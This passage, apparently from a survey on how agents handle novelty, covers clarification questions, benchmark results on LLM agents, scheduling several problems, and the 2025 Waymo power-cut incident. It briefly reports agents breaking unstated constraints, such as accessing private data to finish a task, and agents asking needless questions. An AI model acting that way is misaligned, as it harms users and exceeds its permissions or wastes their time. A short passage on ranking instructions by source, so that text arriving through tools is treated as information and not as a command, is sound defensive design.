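In dialogue systems, an intent is what a user wants, and a request is out-of-scope if it fits none of the known intents. Larson and colleagues published a widely used test in 2019, with 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. They found that classifiers did well on the known intents but struggled to recognise out-of-scope queries.

Language models allow a simpler approach. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a prompt that lists the possible intents, defines an extra out-of-scope label and includes the preceding conversation. The model can then assign that label directly, whereas the smaller trained classifiers in the same work need a separate detection step. The model may still choose a known intent when an out-of-scope request closely resembles it.

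An out-of-scope label also groups together requests that need different responses. A language model can understand "mend my watch" and should say that the robot can't do it. If it can't understand the request, it should ask the guest to rephrase. Some requests that match no single action are still possible. Swapping two blocks is not among CML's seven actions, but three moves would do it if there is a free square.

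### Borrowing the response to a similar task

Word overlap can also help a robot decide whether an unfamiliar task is close enough to a known one. Ghamati, Amirabdollahian and colleagues, in *Cognitive Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper, describe a robot that watches what a person is doing and makes a suitable remark. Its "tasks" are therefore human activities, such as drinking or cleaning, and not spoken commands. One model describes the camera picture in words and another reduces the description to a set of keywords W. The robot then scores each of 14 known activities T:

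score(T) ∝ J(T, W) × Π_j P(w_j | T)

P(w_j | T) is the share of the words stored for activity T that are the keyword w_j. If the similarity exceeds 90%, the robot treats the activity as familiar. Between 60% and 89%, it treats the activity as new but uses the response to the most similar known activity. Below 60%, it should explore, but Ghamati and colleagues leave that for future work.

They report 89% accuracy in simulation and 80% in a 30-minute session with a humanoid robot, but don't say how many activities the session included. The robot treated using a tissue as a kind of cleaning, and lying down as a kind of sitting down. The match between lying and sitting down counted as a success, but a cheerful remark about sitting down would be a bad response to someone who had fallen.

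Another problem is that the formula, taken literally, gives an activity a score of zero if even one keyword has never occurred with it, which is awkward for a system meant to handle new situations. The stored words also include many that describe the background of the videos. "Stairs" was the third most frequent word for drinking, probably because of where the training videos were filmed.

Dividing inputs into familiar, similar and unknown would still work for commands. When a command is only similar to a familiar one, the agent can also ask the speaker what they meant.

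### Asking only when several readings are plausible

An agent that asks about every command is of little use, so it needs a rule for when to ask. In 2023, Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind adapted the conformal method described earlier for alarms to this decision. In their system, KnowNo, a language model lists possible readings of a command and the option "none of these", then gives each a probability.

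The designers collect n calibration commands whose correct readings they know. The score of each command is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct reading. The designers sort the scores in ascending order and let q be the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. For a new command, the robot keeps every reading with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one reading is left, the robot acts on it, and if there are several, it asks for clarification.

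In a constructed example with 99 calibration commands and ε = 10%, q is the 90th-lowest score. If q is 0.85, the robot keeps readings with a probability of at least 15%. For "kill the light in the kitchen", the model gives 97% to switching the light off, so the robot does that. For "take the case to the room", the model gives 55% to room 12, 40% to room 14 and 5% to anything else. Only the two rooms reach 15%, so the robot asks which of them is meant.

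The guarantee is that the robot keeps the correct reading for at least 90% of commands, on average over calibration sets. It can still be right less than 90% of the time when it acts without asking. Out of 1,000 commands, it might ask about 600 and lose the correct reading for 100. If all 100 were among the 400 it acted on without asking, a quarter of those actions would be wrong.

As with alarms, the guarantee can fail when new inputs differ from the calibration set, so the method is weakest for the most unfamiliar speakers. A robot calibrated on business travellers, for example, may be overconfident with children. The method also ignores how much harm a mistake would do. With a 15% cut-off, the robot would disregard a reading with a probability of 10%, even if acting on the other reading could mean cancelling the wrong guest's booking. If a mistake causes a loss L, asking a question causes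 a loss c and the most likely reading has probability p, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L > c, provided the answer settles which reading is right. At p = 90%, the robot should ask whenever a mistake would cause more than ten times the loss that asking would.

### Whether language-model agents ask or guess

Recent tests show that language-model agents often guess. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks that agents could already complete at least partly, and ran the agents to see which deletions made them fail. They then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows how often three models from late 2025 asked at least one question, and the share of tasks they completed in at least one of three attempts, first without the tool and then with it.

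| Model | Tool use: asked | Tool use: completed | Code repair: asked | Code repair: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Asking questions helped a great deal on the tool-use tasks, but asking more did not always help more. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, although Sonnet asked less often and gained more than twice as much per question. Pu and colleagues had a language model judge the questions, and it found unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions.

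The prompt also affected how many questions the agents asked. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 attempts under the ordinary prompt, and 266 when the prompt described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help. The 80 extra questions raised the gain in its average score only from 23.3 to 25.6 points. When the prompt described the user as a very busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and the gain fell to 16.7 points. It seems to have prioritised the most useful questions, but it also dropped some useful ones when told not to disturb the user.

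How often a model asks questions in one test does not reliably predict how often it will ask in another. On tasks set in a simulated software company, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models on underspecified tasks from the same benchmark. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Sonnet's came 50% of the way through. By then, an agent may have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

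*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 48 tasks, with either the goal, the context or the constraints made ambiguous or left out. It ran five models with four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and carries out its tool calls. Nobody answered the agents' questions. In the table, "successful" means the agent finished the task without breaking any of the original constraints.

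| Problem with the instruction | Asked | Finished | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs were successful. Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when the constraints were, probably because an agent without a goal soon gets stuck, while one without constraints can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing. The zero in the last row is partly due to the test, which penalises agents for breaking rules that nobody told them. But people often leave such rules unsaid, and an agent that accesses private data to finish a report has still done harm.

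To estimate the value of asking, Huang and colleagues took each run that included a question and replaced its result with the average result for complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints, because few agents had asked in those runs. The estimate assumes the user's answer would supply everything missing, so real gains would probably be smaller.

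The harness, meaning the software around the model, strongly affected how often the model asked. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of the incomplete tasks when it ran in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% when it ran in OpenClaw. Describing a model as one that asks or one that guesses is therefore misleading unless the harness is also named.

Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test collection. It decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. These figures imply that it also asked needlessly on at least 16% of the clear ones.

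### Several commands in one message

All these tests give the agent one task at a time, but people often put several requests in one message. CML cannot handle this, because it matches each message to a single action. A more capable agent has to split the message, work out how the parts depend on each other, and check for conflicts.

Splitting a command at every "and" doesn't work, since "the black and white suitcase" is one object. Two common test sets from 2020, MixATIS and MixSNIPS, join separate requests with words such as "and". They test whether a system can find each request, but not whether it can tell that one request depends on another.

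A diagram can show dependencies as arrows from each command to those that depend on it. In the invented message "See if room 14 is ready, and if so take my bag there and leave the key on it", the robot cannot carry the bag before it has checked the room, or leave the key before it has delivered the bag. If a command is unclear, the robot has to put off that command and any that depend on it. It can still check the room and deliver the bag if it doesn't understand the part about the key, but it can't start any of the three tasks if it doesn't understand what "ready" means.

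Two commands conflict if no order of carrying them out satisfies both. "Weigh my bag at the desk" and "take my bag upstairs" do not conflict, because the robot can do both if it weighs the bag first. "Keep the side door shut" and "prop the side door open" do conflict. Three commands can conflict even if no two of them do. For example, a robot asked to put three suitcases on a trolley that holds two can load any two of them, but not all three. A contradiction within one person's message may be a correction, as in "take it to room 12, no, 14", where the later words replace the earlier ones.

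When different people's commands conflict, the agent needs a rule for whose to follow. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training language models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, then the user's, then any text that arrives through tools, such as a web page. Under this ranking, the greeting robot would treat a handwritten sign saying "Robots: leave all luggage here" as information about the lobby, not as a command.

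A single ranking is too crude for a hotel, however, because authority should depend on the subject as well as the person. The manager should overrule a guest about fire doors, but not about which of the guest's own rooms a suitcase should go to. If two guests with equal authority disagree about the lobby music, the robot should refer them to an employee rather than obey whoever spoke last.

The agent can act before the command is fully clear by taking any step that belongs to the best plan under every reading that is still plausible. If rooms 12 and 14 are on the same floor, the robot can take the suitcase up in the lift before it knows which room is right. But if the only person who can answer is in the lobby, it should ask before it leaves.

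The chance of error also grows with the number of commands in a message. If the robot keeps the correct reading of each command 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it keeps all the correct readings in a four-command message only 66% of the time. The Bonferroni correction restores the 90% guarantee for the whole message by allowing an error rate of only 2.5% per command, but the robot must then keep more readings and ask more questions.

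### A constructed dialogue with one question

Suppose a guest, Ms Okafor, comes to the desk at four in the afternoon with a suitcase and some flowers. Her booking covers rooms 12 and 14. She tells the robot, "Take my suitcase to the room, leave the flowers there too, prop the side door open for my brother, and order me a taxi for six." The manager has told the robot to keep the side door shut and to ask each guest no more than one question.

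The message contains four commands. The one about the flowers depends on the one about the suitcase, because "there" means whichever room the suitcase goes to. The request about the door conflicts with the manager's instruction, which takes priority on this subject, so the robot does not need to ask about it. It is still unclear which room she means and whether she wants the taxi this evening or tomorrow morning.

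Before asking its question, the robot looks at the booking and finds room 14 under her brother's name. The table shows the expected loss from guessing, in arbitrary units. Asking a question counts as a loss of 1.

| Doubt | Probabilities | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room, before checking the booking | 12: 60%, 14: 40% | 6 | 2.4 |
| Room, after checking the booking | 12: 95%, 14: 5% | 6 | 0.3 |
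| Time of the taxi | Evening: 70%, morning: 30% | 40 | 12 |

After the check, only the question about the taxi is worth asking. The robot replies, "I'll take the suitcase and the flowers to room 12. The side door has to stay shut, so I'll ask reception to let your brother in. Is the taxi for six this evening or six tomorrow morning?" Ms Okafor says it is for the morning; the robot would have guessed the evening. The robot has also told her which room it will use, so she can correct that if it is wrong without being asked.

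Asking "Which room, and which six o'clock?" might have saved the robot a question, but people may answer only half of a double question. Pu and colleagues found that double questions were the most common fault in the questions agents asked.

If Ms Okafor had answered only "Yes, six", the robot would still not know which six o'clock she meant, and it would have used up its questions. It should then pass the taxi request to the receptionist, who can ask her again, and the robot itself should take the suitcase upstairs.

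## Several novelties at once: deciding what to deal with first

A greeting robot may know what to do about a strange animal or a strange liquid but still do badly when both appear together, because each goes on doing harm while the robot deals with the other. Researchers in open-world learning have stated this problem but have hardly begun to solve it. Liu and colleagues offer no method for it, and the HYDRA and Monopoly tests never included two novelties at once. Usable methods come from automated planning and from scheduling, the mathematical study of the order in which a machine or workshop should do its jobs.

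### Three novelties in one lobby

In a constructed example, the robot notices three novelties at once. Each causes a constant loss per second, in arbitrary units, until the robot has dealt with it. The robot can do only one thing at a time.

| Novelty | Response | Loss per second | Seconds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an unfamiliar animal near the lifts | Steer it into an empty office | 6 | 3 |
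| B: an unfamiliar device on the floor by the desk | Push it aside | 4 | 1 |
| C: an unknown liquid spreading from the lifts | Set out barriers | 5 | 5 |

If w_i is the loss per second from novelty i and T_i is the time at which the robot finishes with it, the total loss is Σ w_i T_i. Starting with whatever causes the most loss per second does not always minimise this total. Under that policy, the robot deals with the animal, the liquid and the device in that order and loses 94, but three of the other five orders lose less.

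| Order | Finishing times in seconds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 1, 4, 9 | 4 + 24 + 45 = 73 |
| A, B, C | 3, 4, 9 | 18 + 16 + 45 = 79 |
| B, C, A | 1, 6, 9 | 4 + 30 + 54 = 88 |
| A, C, B | 3, 8, 9 | 18 + 40 + 36 = 94 |
| C, B, A | 5, 6, 9 | 25 + 24 + 54 = 103 |
| C, A, B | 5, 8, 9 | 25 + 48 + 36 = 109 |

The robot finishes at second 9 whichever order it chooses, so the orders differ only in which novelties it leaves until later. Leaving the device until last adds a lot to the total loss because the robot could have stopped the loss from the device with one second of work.

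### The ratio rule

The best order follows from comparing two neighbours in the queue. Suppose the robot is free at time s and will deal with novelties i and j next, which take t_i and t_j seconds. The loss from these two is

- with i first: w_i(s + t_i) + w_j(s + t_i + t_j)
- with j first: w_j(s + t_j) + w_i(s + t_i + t_j)

The first line minus the second is w_j t_i − w_i t_j, so i should go first if

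w_i / t_i > w_j / t_j

Swapping two adjacent tasks does not change when the robot finishes the others. Any order not sorted by this ratio has two adjacent tasks in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total loss, so the sorted order must be best. Scheduling researchers have known this rule since 1956. Here the ratios are 4 for the device, 2 for the animal and 1 for the liquid, which gives the order with a total loss of 73.

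The robot doesn't need accurate estimates to use the rule, so rough descriptions of the three novelties would be enough. If the other figures stay the same, the order remains best as long as the loss per second is between 3 and 12 for the animal, more than 2 for the device and less than 10 for the liquid.

Acting quickly matters more than finding the best order. While the robot thinks, the three novelties together do 15 units of harm per second. The best order leads to 6 fewer units of harm than the second best, so choosing between them justifies at most 0.4 seconds of thought. Thinking for 18.9 seconds, GPT-4's average in the AESOP timing test, would allow about 284 units of harm, far more than acting at once in the worst possible order would.

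The proof assumes that all the novelties are present from the start, that the robot handles them one at a time without interruption, and that the time each one takes does not depend on the order. The last assumption often fails in a real lobby, because the robot has to drive from one novelty to the next. If handling times are uncertain but independent of one another, and the robot fixes its order in advance, using the average times still gives the lowest expected loss.

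The rule also assumes that each loss grows at a constant rate. Suppose the liquid spreads, so that the loss after T seconds is T² instead of 5T. The loss after five seconds is still 25, but from then on it grows much faster than it would at the constant rate. The order B, A, C now loses 109, while the best order, B, C, A, loses 94. An agent that ranks novelties by their current rate of harm will therefore tend to deal too late with problems that are getting worse.

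### Deadlines

Suppose the liquid will reach an electrical socket in the floor at second 8, and the robot must have its barriers in place by then. This rules out the two orders that leave the liquid until last, including the one the ratio rule gives. The best remaining order is B, C, A, with a loss of 88.

Meeting the deadline therefore adds 15 units of damage. If missing it would add less than that, the robot should ignore the deadline and keep to the original order. An agent that treats every deadline as absolute can do more harm than one that treats a missed deadline as a large, one-off loss.

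When only deadlines matter, another simple rule is to deal with the earliest deadline first. If that order misses a deadline, every other order will miss at least one too. For example, suppose the robot had to deal with the animal by second 5 and the liquid by second 7. It would finish the animal at second 3 and the liquid at second 8, so it could not meet both deadlines in any order. The robot can work this out before it moves and call for help immediately instead of at second 7.

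Combining deadlines with different rates of loss makes the problem much harder. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This rarely matters for an agent in a lobby, since six novelties have only 720 orders and a computer can try them all. With ten there are about 3.6 million, and the agent may have to accept a good order instead of the best one.

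### One action for two novelties

The animal and the liquid are both near the lifts. Suppose a glass partition can close off that part of the lobby, no guests are behind it, and closing it takes four seconds. The robot can treat closing it as a single job that stops a loss of 6 + 5 = 11 per second. The job's ratio is 11/4 = 2.75, which is below the device's ratio of 4, so the robot should push the device aside first and then close the partition. It finishes the two jobs at seconds 1 and 5, for a total loss of 4 + 55 = 59, and meets the liquid's deadline.

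Ranking the separate responses could not have produced this plan, because closing the partition is not the chosen response to either novelty alone. A robot that looks up one response for each characterisation, as in SOLA's pairs, can only choose the order in which to carry them out. To find a joint plan, it needs a planner that accepts several goals at once and searches for actions that serve more than one.

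A joint action is not always better, even if it saves time overall. Dealing with the animal and the liquid separately takes eight seconds. If closing the partition took six seconds, the robot would finish sooner but lose 81 instead of 73, because the animal would keep doing harm until second 7 instead of second 4. Without the deadline, the partition is worth using only if it closes within about 5.3 seconds.

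The number of possible combinations also grows quickly, since ten novelties can form 1,013 groups of two or more. An agent can shorten the search by first checking novelties that are close together or may have a common cause, which is one practical use of joint diagnosis. For instance, if a burst pipe caused both the liquid and a failed lift, shutting off the water may be the best first step for both.

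Some actions don't settle any novelty but reduce the harm from all of them. Suppose the robot can ask everyone to stand still, which takes one second and halves all three rates of loss from then on. It loses 15 during that second, and the plan with the partition then loses half of 59, for a total of 44.5. The announcement is worth making if it takes less than about two seconds. Similarly, a car that sees several unfamiliar things ahead can slow down, which reduces the danger from most of them and gives the car more time to plan.

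### Responses that conflict

Two responses can also undo each other. In a variation of the example, the liquid gives off fumes. The best response to the animal is to shut the street doors so that it can't run into traffic, but the best response to the fumes is to open the doors. As with conflicting commands, changing the order does not help, so the robot has to compare the total losses.

| Street doors | Loss from the animal | Loss from the fumes | Total |
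|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Open | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Slightly open | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Opening the doors slightly has the lowest total loss, although it is not the best response to either novelty alone. A robot that chose the best response to each novelty separately would never consider it. It might even shut the doors because of the animal, open them because of the fumes, then shut them again. Before acting, the agent should therefore check whether any planned response would undo another and, if so, choose a single response to both novelties.

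### Looking before deciding

The estimate of 4 per second for the device may be very uncertain. Suppose the device has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being a damaged battery that causes a loss of 40 per second. The average is still 4, so pushing the device aside and then closing the partition still has an expected loss of 59. But the robot could first spend half a second looking closely at the device.

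If the device is harmless, the robot leaves it alone and closes the partition at second 4.5, for a loss of 11 × 4.5 = 49.5. If it is a battery, the robot pushes it aside by second 1.5 and closes the partition by second 5.5, for a loss of 60 + 60.5 = 120.5. The expected loss is 0.9 × 49.5 + 0.1 × 120.5 = 56.6, so looking first is better.

The device has a 90% chance of being harmless. If it is, looking saves the robot from spending a second on it while the animal and the liquid cause a loss of 11. Looking therefore avoids an expected loss of 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. It also delays everything else, which adds an expected loss of 15 per second, so looking is worthwhile only if it takes less than 9.9/15 = 0.66 seconds.

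This assumes that the look is always accurate. Missing a battery would lead to a large loss, because the robot would leave it until after closing the partition. If the robot missed one battery in ten with the half-second look, and pushed every apparently harmless device aside at the end as a precaution, the expected loss would rise to 58.1. If it missed more than about one in six, it would do better not to look.

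Information has no value if it can't change the plan, however uncertain the agent is. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the animal carries a penalty of 3 or 9 per second. Either way, it should push the device aside and then close the partition, so it has no reason to study the animal first. An agent that always investigated the least familiar thing first would often waste time.

### Changing the order as evidence arrives

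A first ranking rarely stays right for long. Suppose the partition has jammed and there is no deadline, so the robot is following the order B, A, C. By second 2, it has pushed the device aside and spent one of the three seconds it needs for the animal. It then sees children walking towards the liquid, which makes the liquid more urgent.

The robot should have started with the liquid if the liquid was causing a loss of more than 10 per second. Now that only two seconds of work on the animal remain, the animal's ratio has risen from 2 to 6/2 = 3, so the robot should switch only if the loss from the liquid is more than 15 per second. If switching would mean restarting the work on the animal from the beginning later, the threshold rises to 18 per second.

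The rule therefore makes switching less likely as a job nears completion, but the robot may still switch too often if the estimates fluctuate. A robot that switched jobs every second and lost its progress each time would never finish anything. The Uber test car lost its tracking history in a similar way. Designers can require a new job to outrank the current one by a clear margin, but the robot then reacts more slowly to real emergencies.

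More novelties may arrive while the robot is busy. It can calculate a ratio for each one and add it to the list, but the order is no longer guaranteed to be the best, because the robot doesn't know what will arrive next. Jobs with low ratios may also wait indefinitely. If something more urgent than the liquid turned up every few seconds, the robot would never set out the barriers. Giving the liquid a deadline, or raising its rate of loss as it spreads, would prevent this.

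### Goal-driven autonomy

Planning researchers have built agents that change their own goals when something unexpected happens, an approach called goal-driven autonomy. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues describe its controller, which sends the current plan's actions to the environment one at a time and uses four steps to process what comes back. The lobby examples here are invented.

1. A discrepancy detector compares the observed state with the expected one and produces a set of discrepancies D. The floor by the lifts is wet, and the robot expected it to be dry.
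2. An explanation generator proposes one or more explanations E. A pipe may have burst.
3. A goal formulator produces zero or more new goals G. Guests should stay away from the lifts.
4. A goal manager adds G to the pending goals and may change which goals the planner is working on. The robot stops greeting guests and sets out barriers.

This cycle easily accommodates several novelties, because D, E and G can each have more than one member. The explanation step can also connect novelties that a simple ranking would treat separately. If the agent attributes both the wet floor and the failed lift to a burst pipe, it can form one goal instead of two.

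Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced the framework and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. They tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation with hostile opponents, hidden information and events the agent did not cause. They report that it performed well and that every component, including goal management, was necessary to the result. In 2013, the same researchers used two simulations to compare goal reasoning with planning once in advance and with replanning for the original goal. Goal reasoning did best, and the most successful behaviour involved responding to things the agent could not observe directly.

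Replanning can find a new route to the old goal, but it can't make a greeting robot stop greeting people. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an agent needs to be able to change its goals, but much weaker evidence about how it should rank them, because an agent can benefit from a goal manager even if its ranking is crude. In the lobby, a manager that always pursued the most harmful problem first would choose the order that loses 94.

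The framework also relies heavily on knowledge supplied by people. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, point out that people have to tell such agents what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. Their algorithm, LGDA, learns this knowledge and stores it as cases. These cases should help with surprises that resemble earlier ones, but they are little use when the agent first encounters an unknown liquid.

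Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox (2022) still called goal management an unsolved problem in *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations*. They list several things an agent may do with a goal, including selecting, changing, delegating and monitoring it. The three-novelty example leaves out delegation, which can change the answer. If a porter dealt with the liquid while the robot handled the device and then the animal, the three would finish at seconds 5, 1 and 4, and the loss would fall from 73 to 53.

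More recently, *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, by De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, formalises how an agent can adopt and drop goals while it is running, when its actions may have more than one outcome. It expresses goals in a logic that covers requirements over time, such as "warn the guests before closing the partition". However, it assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its world and has a model of what its actions might do. The approach therefore allows new goals, but not an unknown liquid whose properties the agent can't observe or whose response to its actions it can't model.

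Alternatively, the agent can minimise a single total loss instead of pursuing separate goals, as the robot does in the lobby example. It then switches between problems whenever that would reduce the total, and needs no rules for ranking goals. But somebody still has to decide how much loss to assign to each second that an unfamiliar problem continues.

### Goals for things the agent has not found yet

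Most planners work with a list of known objects, so a rescue robot using one can't plan to help a wounded person it has not yet found. In 2010, Talamadupula, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed open-world quantified goals to address this. Such a goal covers every object of a given kind that the robot may discover, as in "for every room, if you find a wounded person in it, report where that person is". It can also carry a reward, which lets the planner decide whether looking for wounded people is worth the time.

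When the robot finds two people at once, the general goal produces a specific goal for each person, and the planner can weigh the rewards of those goals against the time left for the main task. The robot therefore doesn't need a separate rule for each combination of discoveries.

A planner needs some assumption about what the robot will find. It can optimistically assume that every room contains a wounded person until the robot has looked. In a constructed example, the robot has 100 seconds to deliver its supplies, the journey takes 70, and searching a room takes 20, so it has time to search one room. Reporting a wounded person adds 100 to a plan's value, and each second of searching subtracts 1. An optimistic planner values each of two rooms at 100 − 20 = 80. If the chance of finding somebody is actually 50% in one room and 10% in the other, the expected values are 50 − 20 = 30 and 10 −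 20 = −10. The robot should search the first room and skip the second, even if it has time for both.

"Open world" also means something different in this planning work than in machine learning. Liu and colleagues describe a 2017 system by Talamadupula and others in which an open world contains new goals, sub-tasks and entities, but the system does not learn or build up knowledge from them. The rescue robot's designers had to know beforehand that it might find wounded people. A quantified goal would therefore cover another unknown guest like David, but not the first appearance of a device that nobody had thought to mention. A very broad goal, such as "keep guests away from anything you can't identify", would cover the device but would not help the robot much in choosing what to do first.

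### One helper for many cars: the San Francisco power cut

In the examples so far, one agent faces several novelties. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco encountered the same novelty, and many of them sent requests for help to the same group of people.

A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, so a single one was not new to them. But a car could also request confirmation from a remote human assistant that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting backlog added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

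Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. It had detected some dark signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal. Cars waited at junctions for an answer, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

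Some accounts count stops as cars. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is impossible if only 829 were in the area. Waymo adds that traffic jams and other drivers' behaviour caused some of the stops, so not all were at dark signals. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

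Waiting for confirmation is a sensible default for one car, but it becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once, because they block the road and make each other wait longer for confirmation. The safety of a default therefore depends on how many agents are likely to use it at the same time. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have shown the problem. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

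A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Suppose all 70 are free to help 800 cars in one city and each answer takes half a minute, so they can give 140 answers a minute. If every car asks for help at every dark junction, each can get an answer only once every 800/140 = 5.7 minutes. If driving between dark junctions takes two minutes and getting an answer takes half a minute, each car spends the other 3.2 minutes waiting in the queue. Asking only at every third junction would remove the queue without adding operators.

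This changes the rule for when an agent should ask a question, which compares the expected loss from a mistake with the loss from asking. In another constructed example, a car is 99% sure it can go, a mistake would mean a loss of 100, and each minute of waiting means a loss of 0.5. The expected loss from going without confirmation is 1, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer takes less than two minutes, and in the overloaded system it takes 3.7. Each question also delays every car behind it in the queue, which a car deciding for itself would not take into account. If a mistake could kill somebody, the loss would be far higher than 100, and the car should look for a place to pull over instead of guessing or blocking the junction.

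The operators also need to choose which car to help first. If all answers take about the same time, the ratio rule means helping the car doing the most harm first, such as one blocking an ambulance. Answering requests in order of arrival can leave that car at the back of the queue. On the day of the power cut, the surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services, and KQED reports that a city emergency dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. From July 2026, a state law requires a human to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

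Ranking each car separately can still give the wrong order. Smith noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free certain cars before the others or at the same time. He expects this to be difficult for a system that treats every car as independent. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the second car can't move until the first one has.

| Car | Loss per second | Seconds needed | Own ratio |
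|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second car, stuck behind the first | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Third car, on another street | 2 | 1 | 2 |

By its own ratio, the first car looks least urgent. An operator who ranked only the cars that could move would free the third car first, then the first, then the second, for a loss of 2 + 3 + 24 = 29. But the first two cars together add 7 per second to the loss and take three seconds to free, which gives them a combined ratio of 2.33. Freeing them before the third car lowers the loss to 2 + 18 + 8 = 28. The difference is small here, but it would be much larger with a line of cars behind the first.

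Waymo has since made two changes that fit this analysis. Sudden increases in requests about dark signals now trigger an internal alert, so the company can react sooner than it did in December. This is novelty detection for the whole fleet, since the number of requests can be unusual even if each request looks ordinary. The company can also mark an entire region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces the number of requests. Like the glass partition in the lobby, this single action deals with many problems at once because they have the same cause.

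However, a region-wide instruction can be wrong in some places. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where cars had to follow the officers' signals instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop. The cars therefore still need to recognise exceptions and ask about them, which should be manageable if exceptions are rare.

SFCTA reports that Waymo has also created "a triage-type of system" for prioritising operational problems. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough staff to ensure faster responses. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the system would deal first with a car blocking an ambulance.

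## Learning from a novelty so that it becomes familiar

Suppose the greeting robot has pushed the strange device aside and welcomed David. If it learns nothing from these encounters, it will have to detect and describe the same things again tomorrow. But a wrong lesson can do more lasting harm than a single bad response, because it can affect every later decision that relies on it.

### From a few pictures to a new class

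In a hypothetical example, another firm's delivery robots start visiting the hotel. The greeting robot could learn to recognise them in five steps.

1. Group the examples. It collects pictures from several visits and works out which ones show the same kind of thing.
2. Get a label. It asks the receptionist, who says "delivery robot". Sometimes the environment supplies the label, as when a slip shows that a floor is slippery. CML's label is the action that the user picks, under which it stores the new phrase.
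3. Create a learning task. The robot keeps some of the labelled pictures for calibration and combines the rest with pictures of things it might confuse with delivery robots.
4. Train. It adds the class and checks that it still recognises John.
5. Recalibrate. It scores the calibration pictures again and sets a new alarm threshold, because the old one belonged to a model with fewer classes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

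Continual learning means learning one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Ideally, old knowledge also makes new tasks easier. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in 1989. Training a neural network on a new task changes weights that the old tasks depend on, so the network gets much worse at those tasks.

A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1) by setting both weights to 0.5. It then trains only on the input (1, 0), whose correct output is 0. Because x₂ is 0, training changes only w₁, which falls to 0. The model now outputs 0.5 for the old input instead of 1. The weights (0, 1) would give the right output for both inputs, so the model had enough capacity, but training on the new input alone could not raise w₂.

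Replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training, would have led the model to those weights. Other methods penalise changes to important weights or reserve part of the network for each task. Designers can also freeze the part of the network that produces the embeddings and train only a small classifier on top. Jafarzadeh and colleagues note that freezing reduces forgetting but doesn't eliminate it, because the classifier can still forget.

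### Why learning new classes depends on detection

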